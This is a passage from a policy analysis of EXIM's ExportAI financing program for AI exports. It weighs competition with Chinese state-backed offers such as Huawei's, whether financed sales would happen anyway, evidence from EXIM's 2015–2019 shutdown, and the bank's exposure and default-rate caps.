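The bank also hasn't made clear whether designated exports with less than 51 percent US content will still need the written jobs plan. Keeping that requirement would answer part of the objection, because EXIM would have a commitment it could check later. The issue may soon extend beyond AI, since the board's agenda for August 20, 2026 included a proposal for more flexible content rules for locomotive and rail exports.

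### No known approvals yet

EXIM doesn't appear to have approved any sale on ExportAI's special terms by early December 2026. No export could have qualified before November 16, when Commerce made its first designations.

Large deals usually need longer than that. On May 21, the day the board approved ExportAI, it also considered whether to notify Congress about financing Boeing aircraft for Korean Air, according to EXIM's *Agenda of the Open and Closed Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2026). About a month later, EXIM's June 23 agenda listed the deal for final approval. A data center loan that followed the same steps after November 16 would probably still be waiting for final approval.

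EXIM's staff can approve deals below $20 million without a board vote, so a small server or software sale could move faster and might not appear on a board agenda. The guarantee for the Ivorian data center predates ExportAI, so it doesn't count as an approval under the program.

Exporters may also announce that they have a letter of interest from EXIM, in which the bank states only that it is willing to consider the deal. Companies typically request these letters while bidding or negotiating, to show the customer that financing may be available. A letter of interest can sound like an approval, but the exporter or buyer must still submit a formal application, which the bank can turn down.

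## The case for the program: competing with China's state-backed offers

The Trump administration presents AI exports as a contest with China. "This is a race America has to win," the Commerce official David Fogel told the July congressional hearing, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*. The White House first announced the exports program in its AI Action Plan, which describes it as a way to keep other countries from turning to America's rivals, according to the law firm Steptoe. When EXIM launched ExportAI, it similarly promised to speed up the spread of American technology "before our competitors can gain ground."

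### Why a loan might decide the sale

The argument starts with timing, since many governments are now choosing their first large AI systems. Egypt and Malaysia both considered Chinese chips for government projects in 2026. A State Department spokesperson said Washington was discussing American AI with dozens of countries, including Egypt, according to *Huawei Offers to Build AI Centers for Egypt, and Washington Moves* (2026) in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah.

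The choice may also be hard to undo. In a Substack essay, *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race*, Adeli (2026) points out that the company that supplies the chips may go on to supply the software, maintenance, security and next generation of hardware. Engineers tune software for one company's chips and have to adapt it before it runs well on another's. Once a ministry has moved its records onto a system and trained its staff to run it, changing supplier means redoing much of that work. Switching does seem hard for government systems, but the owner of a data center has to replace its chips after several years and can invite new bids then.

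Supporters of the program also expect Chinese sellers to offer financing. The usual precedent is telecoms, where Chinese state banks lent developing countries the money to buy networks from Huawei, which now makes China's leading AI chips. *Trump Administration Moves to Finance Global Adoption of US AI* describes ExportAI as a way to help American systems that might otherwise lose to cheaper or state-supported Chinese ones.

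A better product could lose because its financing is more expensive. Suppose a health ministry is comparing an American and a Chinese AI system that each cost $100 million. It has $15 million in cash and needs to borrow the other $85 million for five years. A commercial bank would charge 9 percent for the American purchase, while a Chinese state bank offers 4 percent for the Chinese one. If the ministry repays the loan in ten equal installments, it will pay about $21 million in interest on the American system and $9 million on the Chinese one. Even if the American system is better, the ministry may not think it is worth an extra $12 million. An EXIM loan at 5 percent would shrink the difference to a little over $2 million, before EXIM's exposure fee. And if no commercial bank will lend to the ministry, the American company may be unable to make a realistic offer without EXIM.

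The financing may also need to be ready early. Some governments offer tied aid, which is subsidized credit on condition that the buyer uses their country's suppliers. Exporters have told EXIM that by the time it can match such an offer, the buyer is well into negotiations with the other side and doesn't take the American offer seriously. That is an argument for a standing program like ExportAI, which lets an exporter discuss financing in its first meeting with a buyer.

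Commerce asked companies about financing before it wrote the program's rules. In an October 2025 request for information, it asked which kinds of federal support would be most useful to the groups it chose, according to Steptoe. The 78 applications that followed don't show how many companies need a loan, because designation also brings other kinds of help.

In EXIM's survey for 2025 of companies that already use the bank, 62 percent of respondents rated it less competitive than other export credit agencies. Respondents said foreign agencies work more closely with applicants while reviewing a deal. They also complained that EXIM asks for a finance ministry's guarantee on every loan to a government buyer, while other agencies will accept an understanding that the government stands behind a borrower such as a state-owned utility. These complaints come from many industries and compare EXIM with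 foreign agencies in general, so they provide little evidence about whether AI companies lose sales to China.

### How much export credit China provides

EXIM estimates that China's two export credit agencies, China Eximbank and the insurer Sinosure, together provided $23.5 billion of medium- and long-term export credit in 2025. EXIM provided $5.1 billion, less than a quarter as much. The ten largest providers were:

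| Country | Medium- and long-term export credit, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Italy | $26.4 billion |
| China | $23.5 billion |
| France | $19.8 billion |
| South Korea | $7.5 billion |
| Germany | $6.9 billion |
| Finland | $5.2 billion |
| United States | $5.1 billion |
| Belgium | $4.6 billion |
| Denmark | $3.7 billion |
| United Kingdom | $3.2 billion |

EXIM rose from tenth place in 2024 to seventh in 2025, which its chairman called a measure of the bank's "renewed competitive drive." The ranking is not a very good measure of that, because less than $2 billion separates seventh place from tenth and a single large deal can move a country several places. Italy's total rose by almost $10 billion in 2025, mainly because of cruise ships, and a nuclear project accounted for much of the increase in France's total.

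China still provides far more export credit than the United States, but its 2025 total was roughly 40 percent below its 2018 peak, which EXIM puts at about $39 billion. *The U.S. Export-Import Bank Was Built for a Different Era*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary (Akhter 2026), reports that China provided about 90 percent as much export credit as the G7 countries combined from 2015 to 2019. That period led Congress to give EXIM its China program. EXIM's figures for 2025 add up to about $63 billion for the G7, which would put China at 37 percent of the G7 total. The two estimates may not count exactly the same things, but the difference is big enough to suggest a real change.

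It is also unclear how much of the Chinese money supports AI. EXIM lists infrastructure, transportation and energy as the major sectors in 2025, with large sums going to railways in Egypt, Vietnam, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan. The report identifies no AI data center or chip sale that either Chinese agency financed.

EXIM responds that Chinese financing has become harder to see because state-owned companies and banks now do some of the lending and risk-taking that export credit agencies used to do. EXIM built a small dataset of Chinese companies' foreign deals in its ten transformational fields. The number of deals more than doubled between 2018 and 2019, just as official export credit fell, and then stayed at about 50 a year through 2025. EXIM included Huawei, which is privately owned, because it makes so many deals in these fields.

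China's agencies also provided roughly $24 billion of official investment support in 2025, about 45 percent of the world total of $52.5 billion. This money backs companies' projects and subsidiaries abroad and doesn't depend on an export sale, so the export credit ranking leaves it out.

All of these figures are estimates, and the true total could be higher because neither Chinese agency answered EXIM's request for data and China Eximbank puts confidentiality clauses in its loans to governments. But the dataset of company deals covers everything from water treatment to biotechnology, and EXIM gives no separate figure for AI. China clearly has the means to finance a large AI export, but finding out whether it does so requires looking at actual sales.

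### Huawei's bids abroad

By August 2026, Huawei had been trying to sell its Ascend AI chips abroad for more than a year without a confirmed export, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026). In 2025 it approached buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia with a couple of thousand chips. It offered only its second-best model because it couldn't make enough of the best one.

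Huawei's bid in Egypt was more ambitious. It offered the government 1,408 of its top chips, from the Ascend 950 series, to train AI models, and another 600 chips, either the same kind or an older one, to run the models after training. It planned to finish building in 12 months. When the Trump administration heard about the bid, the State Department approached Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about a rival offer. This may have been the first time the United States and China competed directly for a government's AI data center contract, according to Al-Eqtisadiah, which drew on reporting by Bloomberg.

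What happened next is less clear. China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Cairo at the start of September. He and Egypt's president agreed to cooperate on AI but signed no deal. On September 9, Egypt announced a $1 billion, 200-megawatt data center that would use Nvidia's technology. *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) treats this as an American victory. It appeared in Alhurra, an Arabic-language outlet that the US government set up.

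Huawei may not have lost, though. Estado de Minas' *Egito pretende construir centro de dados de IA de US$ 1 bilhão* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, mentions Huawei's bid but doesn't say that Egypt rejected it. The Nvidia-based project also appears to be separate from the one Huawei bid on. Its developers are Vodafone Business, Elsewedy Electric and Cassava Technologies, rather than the American group that the State Department was trying to assemble. Its initial phase will last three years and start with a 20-megawatt site costing $200 million. Huawei's bid was for government centers that would serve the military and surveillance agencies, among others, so Egypt could build both projects.

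The bid is weak evidence about Chinese credit, because the press accounts give neither a price nor financing terms. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, argues that Egypt's decision is mainly financial, because the country has more than $165 billion of external debt and has doubled its currency swap line with China. This is good reason to think a Chinese loan would appeal to Egypt, especially as China Eximbank already finances the country's railways, but it doesn't show that anyone offered a loan for the chips.

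EXIM might not have been able to do much about this sale either. The ban on financing defense goods would probably have ruled out the military part of an American counteroffer. The surveillance systems might have raised similar questions, since Huawei's proposed partner, iFlytek, offered technology to recognize people and vehicles using a national population database.

Malaysia could become a clearer case. In September 2026, it was leaning towards Huawei's chips for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project to give the country more control over its data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). If it chooses Huawei, it would be the first foreign government known to have formally chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones, according to Sizov's *Malaysia Considers Huawei Chips for an AI Project Despite a US Warning* (2026). The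 $494 million covers the whole project, so Huawei's share might be much smaller. As of September 8, Malaysia had not announced a supplier and the number of chips was still unclear (Wang, *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, 2026).

The Malaysian case supports the administration's claim that American companies face real competition, but it gives weaker support to the claim about credit. The money appears to come from Malaysia's own budget, and a person familiar with the government's discussions told Bloomberg that the government saw the choice as purely commercial. If so, Huawei may be winning because of its price or because Malaysia wants to keep control of its data. A cheaper American loan would help American companies compete on price, but it would not address Malaysia's concern about control.

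Evidence from elsewhere is limited. In June, Huawei was only considering whether to offer Ascend chips in Latin America (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). In Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, Lee reports dozens of agreements with Chinese technology companies since 2018, many for surveillance and smart-city systems. The largest with a published value is a $206 million joint venture with SenseTime, a facial recognition company, announced in 2022. The parties haven't disclosed the terms of many others, so some could be larger.

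### How many chips China can spare

A Chinese bank can lend a buyer money for Huawei's chips, but US restrictions on chipmaking equipment have held back Huawei's production for years. Huawei still trails Nvidia by a wide margin in both the output and capability of its AI chips, according to Al-Eqtisadiah.

Every chip that Huawei exports is therefore one that Chinese companies can't use, and they badly need more. The Egyptian bid reflects this shortage, since its 2,008 chips would have roughly the computing power of a few hundred of Nvidia's best, which is tiny by the standards of large American AI companies. Huawei would probably struggle to supply another government with a data center a hundred times that size, whatever loan came with the offer.

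EXIM itself calls American companies "by far the dominant players" in AI hardware exports. This makes it harder to argue that they need help now. The administration could reply that a lead is easiest to defend early. Huawei offered foreign buyers only its second-best chips in 2025 and its top series in 2026, which suggests that its supply is improving. If the first supplier in a country tends to keep the business, American companies would benefit from signing up as many governments as they can while Huawei has little to sell.

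A small sale can also be important. A working Huawei system in Cairo would show other governments that the company can deliver, and 2,008 chips might be enough to run several ministries' services. So a shortage of chips limits China's share of the world market over the next few years, but Huawei could still win a few government contracts with long-term political value. ExportAI would be most useful in competing for those contracts, where buyers also tend to need credit.

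### Rented computing and free models

Buyers can use Chinese AI without importing chips by renting computing power on Huawei's machines. On November 30, 2026, Huawei opened its Ascend 950 cloud service to customers outside China, two months after launching it at home, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei says the service can keep a training run going for 40 days and recover from a failure within 10 minutes.

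Export credit matters less in this market. A customer that rents computing by the month doesn't need a five-year loan, and it can switch providers more easily than one that owns $100 million of hardware. It will probably care more about price, reliability and where its data goes than about financing. ExportAI can still help, because EXIM can insure or guarantee larger cloud contracts. Huawei also needs the same scarce chips for its cloud service as for its exports.

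Chinese AI models spread more easily still, because many are open-weight and free to download. The journalists Alper and Nellis reported in May 2026 that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had become widely used over the previous year.

A government that wants to run a model on its own machines, without depending on a foreign company, may prefer a free Chinese model to a closed American one, even if the American one is better. To compete for that government, American companies would need good open-weight models of their own. An EXIM loan can do little to help, since a free model needs no financing.

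The administration's answer is the full-stack package. If a hospital buys servers, models and applications together, it has less reason to look for a Chinese model. But if it uses an ExportAI loan to buy only the American servers, it can still download a Chinese model and run it on them, so the loan could increase the use of Chinese models as well as sales of American hardware.

One link between models and chips favors the program. In April 2026, DeepSeek released a free model tailored to Huawei's chips, which some AI advocates saw as a sign that China wants influence in both hardware and software. If Chinese models come to run best on Chinese chips, their popularity could create demand for Huawei's hardware. More American data centers abroad would then give developers less reason to build for Huawei first. This concern is reasonable, but the shortage of Huawei chips outside China limits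 the effect for now.

### What evidence of lost sales would look like

The administration's case is strongest for large hardware sales to governments that can't borrow cheaply. Even for those sales, it rests mostly on the financing China could offer. No Chinese state loan appears in the public accounts of Huawei's bids in Egypt and Malaysia, and neither country is known to have turned down an American offer because the Chinese one had better financing.

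A persuasive example would be a tender in which an American company made a serious offer and lost to a Chinese competitor. The record would need to show both prices, what each system could do, and the interest rate, length and source of any Chinese loan. It would also need to rule out other explanations, such as a delayed US export license or a buyer that distrusted American suppliers. One such case would show that the problem exists, and several in different countries would suggest that it is common enough to justify a special program.

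If American companies usually beat Chinese offers that come with state credit, the credit is less of a threat than it would seem from the losses alone. Even a loss wouldn't prove that EXIM could have saved the sale, since the buyer might have chosen Huawei whatever interest rate EXIM offered.

The US government is well placed to collect this evidence. Commerce already asks applicants about their foreign competition, and EXIM can ask them to show that a rival has government backing. The two agencies could publish anonymized results, including the sales that American companies lost and the terms of the winning offers. Malaysia's choice of supplier would be a useful first entry if the Malaysian government discloses how it is paying.

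## The objection that the sales would happen anyway

Suppose EXIM lends a telecom company in the Gulf $85 million toward a $100 million purchase of American servers, and the company would otherwise have bought the same servers with a loan from its own bank. EXIM could report $100 million of supported exports, but its loan would not have increased American sales. Two groups of critics expect deals like this. One wants the government to promote AI exports but worries that it will back the wrong ones. The other wants Congress to close EXIM or scale back export subsidies in general.

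### Supporters who worry about easy deals

*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the administration should treat the Commerce Department's program as "economic statecraft," not as a way to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. Winter-Levy and Tawil are not hostile to promoting AI exports. In a March report for the Institute for Progress, Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, had already called the program a "genuine opportunity" and made recommendations for it.

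The March report argues that the government should be selective because it has too few diplomats and technical experts to negotiate in every market, and too little money to support the industry's expansion everywhere. If officials spend months on a sale to a rich buyer, they have less time for a sale that needs their help. The report recommends using tools that companies lack, such as diplomacy and influence over regulation, where those tools can remove a barrier to American sales.

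The program's rules may allow support for sales that would happen anyway. *An AI Exports Program Without a Map*, a newsletter essay by consensusdrift, describes two kinds of "gravity." Commercial gravity draws companies to easy markets, where they would make sales without help. Political gravity draws officials to deals that they or well-placed companies want, whether or not those deals matter strategically. Commerce's April rules name no priority markets and don't define "national interest," so they do little to counter either.

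EXIM has also faced concerns about favoritism. In a July letter, a member of the Senate Banking Committee (2026) complained that the bank's chairman had failed to answer key questions about conflicts of interest. The senator asked questions but didn't establish that EXIM favored anyone.

*What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin think tank GPPi, questions whether AI companies need the program, since their global distribution already seems to work well. Companies might use public help for sales they could make alone, and the government might claim those sales as political wins. Companies' comments to the Commerce Department suggest broad support for the program, but this is weak evidence that they need it, because companies have reason to welcome free help either way.

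Commerce prefers proposals with proven demand, but the stronger the demand, the more likely the sale is to go ahead without the government. A good candidate for ExportAI would have a committed buyer and lack only one thing, such as a five-year loan. The new on-demand applications should make these cases easier to find.

One reply from supporters is that promotion can speed up good deals that have stalled because a buyer lacks awareness or capacity, as Leicht argues in *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*. If a ministry buys an American system in 2027 instead of 2030, the program has achieved something even though the sale would have happened eventually. The earlier sale matters more if a Chinese company might win the contract in the meantime. But a buyer that lacks capacity may need engineers and advisers more than it needs a loan.

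The second reply is less convincing. The Washington Examiner opinion article *America has a plan to win the AI export race* concedes that well-connected firms have too often captured export promotion programs. It argues that the consortium requirement solves this because no company can qualify alone. But Commerce's rules would let one very large company supply most of a package, and a consortium of five rich companies may not need public help any more than one rich company does.

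### The corporate-welfare charge

Free-market critics object to EXIM as a whole. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Congress argued for years before the 2019 renewal over whether the bank's lending was "corporate welfare." Citizens Against Government Waste's *Export-Import Bank Should Not Be Reauthorized* (2026) repeats the charge ahead of this year's deadline. It argues that the bank subsidizes large, profitable companies that could easily borrow from commercial banks. Its examples include Boeing, Caterpillar, Halliburton, Dell and Chevron. It also objects to help for foreign buyers, such as an $830 million guarantee for Air China.

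The statement doesn't mention ExportAI, but the argument applies easily to AI. Dell, for example, is a major seller of AI servers.

Bryan Riley of the National Taxpayers Union takes a milder position in *Congress Should Review Export-Import Bank Mission Creep* (Riley, 2026). In March, he urged senators to limit EXIM to export finance and to support negotiations to end export subsidies worldwide. He wrote two months before the ExportAI vote, so he doesn't discuss the program either.

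Riley says EXIM's function is to take risks the private sector won't accept, while Citizens Against Government Waste says private banks would happily finance EXIM's big customers. Each could be right about some loans, but both criticisms are unlikely to apply fully to the same loan. A loan that a private bank would have made on similar terms adds no exports but probably carries little risk. If no private bank would make the loan, EXIM may well add a sale, but taxpayers take on a risk that lenders refused.

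Business groups reply that EXIM mostly helps small companies. CalChamber (2026), California's chamber of commerce, says that more than 87 percent of the bank's transactions in fiscal 2025 directly supported small businesses. Their share is much smaller when measured in dollars. Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) report in *Who Benefits from the Export-Import Bank Aid?* that small and medium-sized businesses received only 22 percent of EXIM's support by value in 2014. Loan guarantees made up 4 percent of transactions that year but 56 percent of the money. Large deals still mattered in 2025, when aircraft accounted for 28.1 percent of EXIM's exposure, according to Akhter.

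A guarantee for a $400 million data center would count as one transaction, and so would an insurance policy for a small exporter. Most of ExportAI's transactions could therefore help small companies while most of its money supported sales by large ones.

But EXIM's help may be necessary even when the seller is large. Dell can borrow easily, while a hospital group that wants to buy Dell's servers may not be able to. When EXIM lends to buyers, the buyer's access to credit usually matters more than the seller's.

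### Why additionality is hard to measure

EXIM can't observe what would have happened to an export if it had refused to finance it. Applicants know more about their alternatives than EXIM does, and they have an incentive to say they need the money. Even a rejection letter from a commercial bank proves little on its own, because a lender that refuses a ten-year loan might have agreed to a five-year one, and the buyer might have accepted it.

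Comparing companies that use EXIM with those that don't is also misleading. A fast-growing exporter may apply because it has more orders than it can finance, so its exports would have risen anyway. And if EXIM helps one American server maker beat another, the winner's exports rise while the country's total stays the same.

The bank's profits may be a sign that its loans are safe enough for private banks to make. Climate Leadership Council's *To Be More Effective, EXIM Needs More Money* explains that most of EXIM's deals are so low-risk that the bank expects to make money on them, nearly $160 million in fiscal 2026. Supporters cite such figures with pride, and the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) says that EXIM has earned the Treasury a net $9.8 billion since 1992.

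This objection has some good answers. *EXIM's Exit* (Matray, Müller and colleagues, 2025) points out that EXIM can turn an unpaid commercial debt into a claim between governments, which a private bank can't do. EXIM can also draw on embassies for information about a country. And because few banks specialize in risky export markets, those that do may charge high markups or restrict credit. So a profitable EXIM loan may still produce a sale that wouldn't have happened otherwise, and we can't tell from the profit alone whether it did.

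### Four years without large loans

The best evidence comes from a period when EXIM largely stopped lending. Its charter lapsed on July 1, 2015, and the bank could offer no new support until December. In late July its board also lost the quorum it needed to approve deals above $10 million, and did not regain it until 2019. Financing fell from $19 billion in 2014 to $4 billion in 2016, according to Benmelech and Monteiro.

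Lending fell mostly for political reasons. The Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Richard Shelby, opposed President Obama's nominees to the board. Exporters kept applying at about the same rate, and by 2019 EXIM had $40 billion of applications waiting. This helps researchers, who could learn little about what the lending achieves from a fall caused by lower demand.

Project 2025's *Mandate for Leadership*, a conservative policy program, concludes that the shutdown did not affect US exports, since they grew strongly with commercial financing. But total exports are a poor test because they also depend on oil prices, the value of the dollar and growth abroad. EXIM supports such a small share of them that even a severe loss for its customers might not be visible in the total. A better test compares the products and buyers that relied on EXIM with similar ones that didn't.

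### What happened to American exporters

Matray and colleagues obtained EXIM's lending records through a freedom-of-information request and matched them to international trade data covering about 5,000 products and 220 destinations. If EXIM had often supported sales of American turbines to Brazil, for example, they compared those sales simultaneously with American exports that had received no EXIM support and with turbines that other developed countries sold to Brazil. If Brazil had wanted fewer turbines, German turbine sales there should have fallen too.

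In the latest version of *Industrial Policy and Capital Misallocation in Exporting*, Matray, Müller and colleagues (2026) estimate that exports fell by about $4.49 for each dollar of EXIM financing lost in the shutdown. The decline started in mid-2015 and lasted through 2019. They still found it when they excluded Boeing or any single industry.

*EXIM's Exit* also looks at publicly listed companies. Compared with other exporters, those that had used EXIM saw revenue fall by 12 percent, capital by 14 percent and employment by 10 percent. An earlier version of the paper put the fall in global sales at 18 percent, a figure that still circulates.

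The researchers use working capital to explain how a dollar of financing can support more than four dollars of exports. Working capital is the money a company needs to make and ship goods before the customer pays, and a typical estimate is 20 to 25 cents for each $1 of exports. An exporter can also reuse the same credit for later orders.

That explanation doesn't fit a data center loan very well. EXIM normally lends the buyer up to 85 percent of the price, so even if the sale depended entirely on the loan, each dollar lent would support only about $1.18 of exports. The sale could lead to later orders, but multiplying ExportAI's loans by 4.49 would be the wrong way to estimate new exports.

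Benmelech and Monteiro doubt that the effect on company sales is as large as Matray and colleagues estimate. The average exporter in that study had received EXIM support worth about 5 percent of its sales, and Benmelech and Monteiro argue that it should lose roughly that much at most. They were responding to an earlier estimate of 17 percent, but the newer estimate of 12 percent is still well above 5 percent. Matray and colleagues could answer that a company short of cash loses more than the order EXIM would have financed, because it then has less money to invest in other orders.

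The comparison with other countries may also exaggerate the loss. If a German company won a turbine sale that an American company lost, American exports would fall and German exports would rise, so the gap between them would grow by more than the American loss. Still, the losses appear in several kinds of data, which makes it hard to believe that EXIM had no effect.

Companies short of finance lost the most, and exports to countries with weak legal systems, higher perceived risk or less developed financial markets fell more. Companies with less to gain from extra capital barely changed their investment. The researchers acknowledge that this fits the critics' view that some EXIM support is a windfall.

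### What happened to Boeing's customers

Boeing is a good test of the corporate-welfare charge because it was EXIM's biggest beneficiary. Before 2014 it accounted for 35 percent of the bank's support. Benmelech and Monteiro studied 14,446 aircraft orders from 436 airlines between 2013 and 2018. They compared airlines that already flew Boeing aircraft with airlines that had none, which were unlikely to order from Boeing even in normal times. They measured how the chance that an order went to Boeing changed after the shutdown:

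| Airlines that already flew Boeing aircraft | Change in Boeing's share of orders |
|---|---|
| All | No significant change |
| In richer countries | No change |
| In poorer countries | Down about 30 percent |
| With more cash | No decline |
| With less cash | Down 69 percent |

The result for all airlines is striking because EXIM had guaranteed loans for 12 percent of Boeing's commercial aircraft sales by value in 2014. Many airlines borrowed elsewhere. The chance that private lenders alone financed a Boeing purchase rose by 13 percentage points, and by more in developed countries.

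Airlines in poorer countries had more trouble. Yet airlines in richer countries had received roughly half of EXIM's support for Boeing before the shutdown. Benmelech and Monteiro estimate that moving this support to airlines in poorer countries would have raised Boeing's orders by 16 percent.

The study found no significant change, but that doesn't prove that the average effect was exactly zero. It had no data on prices, so it can't rule out that Boeing kept customers by offering discounts. Some airlines may have postponed orders until EXIM reopened, and Boeing customers' fleets did grow slightly older compared with other airlines' fleets. The results on cash are less certain than the others because the study could match only 72 airlines to financial reports.

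Benmelech and Monteiro warn against applying the average result to other industries. Boeing has only one major rival, and airlines rarely switch between the two because they would have to retrain pilots and change their maintenance. Aircraft are also excellent collateral because a lender can repossess one and lease it to another airline.

### How AI differs from aircraft

No one has studied EXIM's effect on AI exports, and the shutdown ended before the AI boom. Nvidia resembles Boeing in some ways, but it is richer. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had reached $115.8 billion, with net income of $65.3 billion. Nvidia's weekly revenue is now about equal to the total financing EXIM approved in fiscal 2025.

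A company that profitable could often solve a customer's financing problem itself. The health ministry in the earlier example wanted to borrow $85 million for an American AI system. Cutting its interest rate from 9 to 5 percent would save it about $9 million over five years, before EXIM's fee. A seller that keeps more than half of its revenue as profit could offer a similar discount, but a server maker that expected to earn $5 million on the sale would lose money by doing so.

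A discount is less useful if nobody will lend to the ministry. Nvidia could lend it the money, but a chip company may not want to spend years collecting debts from foreign governments. EXIM is more likely to affect whether a sale happens when the buyer can't get a loan elsewhere than when it only wants a lower interest rate.

The shortage of advanced chips creates another problem. If Nvidia can sell every chip it can get made, a loan to a hospital in Jakarta may only move the hospital ahead of another customer. American exports would then rise only if the other customer is American, and Nvidia's total sales wouldn't rise either way. The US government might still prefer the hospital to get the chips for foreign policy reasons, perhaps to keep out a Chinese supplier.

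This argument is weaker for other parts of an AI package. A company that sells X-ray software can usually serve another hospital without turning away an existing customer, and makers of cooling equipment can expand production. The chip shortage may also ease before EXIM's loans mature.

EXIM financing is more useful for chips than for aircraft because chips are worse collateral. They lose value faster, and a lender that repossessed advanced chips might need an export license to move them to another country. So private banks may hesitate to finance an AI data center even for a buyer that could easily get a loan for an airliner.

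The shutdown studies also measure the effect of losing most of EXIM's lending, whereas ExportAI mainly changes how much the bank can lend. In the earlier example of a $400 million data center with some equipment shipped from Asia, the 2020 rules allowed $255 million and ExportAI might allow $340 million. The program should be judged by whether the sale depends on the extra $85 million. A rich buyer could probably borrow it elsewhere, but a buyer that had already exhausted its other sources might have to cancel.

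### Which buyers need the credit

Both shutdown studies suggest that EXIM adds the most when buyers or exporters have few other sources of finance. An ExportAI guarantee in Côte d'Ivoire is therefore more promising than one for a Gulf government with large oil revenues. Egypt is also a plausible candidate, because its heavy foreign debt makes borrowing difficult.

A country's income is only a rough guide to whether a buyer there needs EXIM's financing. A new cloud company in Poland may have no credit history, while a state oil company in a poorer country may borrow easily. EXIM would do better to look at the buyer's own cash, debts and loan offers.

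Neither Commerce nor EXIM appears to reserve ExportAI's terms for buyers who struggle to borrow. The 2019 exemption, under which AI exporters don't have to show that they face Chinese competition, removed one possible check on whether a sale needs EXIM's help.

Giving priority to buyers in poorer countries could improve the program. Stanley (2026), in *Reauthorizing EXIM to Build Jobs in the United States and Africa*, makes a related case for using the renewal of EXIM's charter to increase trade and investment with African countries. But private lenders often refuse these buyers for good reason, so the loans most likely to create extra sales may also be the most likely to go unpaid.

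### The records that would settle it

Besides the terms of rival offers, EXIM could publish a few anonymized facts about each ExportAI deal that would make the question much easier to answer:

- what private lenders offered, including the interest rate, amount and length of the loan
- how much cash and debt the buyer had
- whether the seller had offered a discount or a loan of its own
- when the buyer agreed to the purchase, and whether the contract depended on EXIM's support

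The last item could be especially revealing. If a buyer signed an unconditional contract two months before anyone approached EXIM, the sale would probably have gone ahead anyway.

Approved deals alone don't show whether the sales would have happened without EXIM, so the bank should also follow up on applications that it rejected or that exporters withdrew. A year later, it could ask whether the buyer bought the American system, chose a foreign one or bought nothing. The fairest comparison would be between deals that EXIM narrowly approved and deals that it narrowly rejected, since they are likely to be similar in other ways.

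EXIM could also test its own outreach by contacting similar exporters at different times and checking whether those it reached first sold more abroad. Matray and colleagues cite a study of Sweden's export credit agency, which had marketed its services only to companies on one side of a cutoff. The study compared companies just on either side of that cutoff and found that the marketing increased exports.

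If nearly all the rejected buyers bought the American system anyway, the free-market critics would be right about ExportAI. If rich buyers did so but poorer ones didn't, redirecting the program, as Winter-Levy and Tawil advise, would look better than closing it. If many buyers, both rich and poorer, chose a Chinese system that came with a loan, the administration would have the evidence of lost sales that it now lacks.

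## How much risk the bank should take with public money

If EXIM concentrates on buyers whom private lenders have refused, it should expect some of them to stop paying. Congress limits this risk with an exposure cap, which sets a ceiling on EXIM's outstanding loans, guarantees and insurance, and a default-rate cap, which restricts new lending when too many payments are overdue. Bills now before Congress would loosen one or both caps. Lawmakers must also decide whether to renew the bank's charter, which expires on December 31, 2026.

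### The $135 billion ceiling

The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* caps EXIM's exposure at $135 billion for each fiscal year through 2027. EXIM had $34.8 billion outstanding on September 30, 2025, up from $34.1 billion a year earlier, according to its management report for the year. That was about 26 percent of the cap, which left about $100 billion unused. In February 2026, the board approved a loan of up to $10 billion for Project Vault, which would bring the total to about $45 billion if nothing else changed.

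ExportAI is unlikely to reach this ceiling soon. In September 2025, EXIM had room for nearly 300 loans of $340 million, the size of the loan in the earlier data center example.

One Senate bill, S. 4781, would still raise the cap to $205 billion for fiscal years 2027 to 2033, according to the Congressional Research Service. *Strengthening EXIM, Strengthening America* (Ahn and Hiltibran, 2026), a May memo for the think tank Third Way, suggests the same limit to put EXIM on an equal footing with the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), which backs private investment abroad. Congress had just raised the DFC's limit from $60 billion to $205 billion.

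Their better argument is that short-term insurance comes off EXIM's books within a year or so and makes room for new business, while a loan for a nuclear plant can stay there for decades. If EXIM takes on many such projects, it will need a higher ceiling. At the fiscal 2025 pace of $8.7 billion in approvals, though, the bank would need more than 11 years to use up its spare $100 billion, even if no borrower repaid anything. A few more loans the size of Project Vault would shorten that considerably, but AI exports alone don't justify the increase.

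### How the law counts defaults

The default-rate cap is more likely to affect AI lending. The U.S. Code requires EXIM to calculate its default rate at least once a quarter by dividing its borrowers' overdue payments by the total financing involved.

EXIM's *Default Rate Report* (2025) sets out the default calculation for March 2025. The bank started with $1,218 million in overdue direct-loan payments and claims it had paid on guarantees and insurance. It then subtracted the $634 million it had recovered and added $11 million in collection costs, which left about $596 million.

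The bank then divided this by $64.1 billion, the total it had disbursed for deals that hadn't yet reached their final repayment date, to get a default rate of 0.93 percent. That total included money borrowers had already paid back, so it was almost twice the bank's exposure of $33.1 billion.

The law sets the default cap at 2 percent of a $64.1 billion base, or $1.28 billion. Because $596 million was already overdue, EXIM had room for another $686 million in defaults before triggering the cap. Taking 2 percent of the roughly $34 billion outstanding gives a similar figure, $680 million, but that calculation uses the wrong base and the similarity is a coincidence.

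### How big a bad loan would have to be

The effect of a default depends on how much of the loan EXIM counts. With a direct loan, EXIM first counts only the installments that are at least 30 days late, then the whole remaining balance once it decides that the borrower can no longer repay. With a guarantee, it counts the claims it pays. If EXIM pays off the commercial bank in full, as in the earlier hospital example, it counts the whole remaining debt at once.

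Suppose EXIM makes a new direct loan for an AI data center, to be repaid in ten equal installments, and the buyer receives all the money but never makes a payment. The table shows how large the loan would have to be to raise the March 2025 default rate to 2 percent, ignoring interest and recoveries.

| What EXIM counts as overdue | Size of loan that would trigger the cap |
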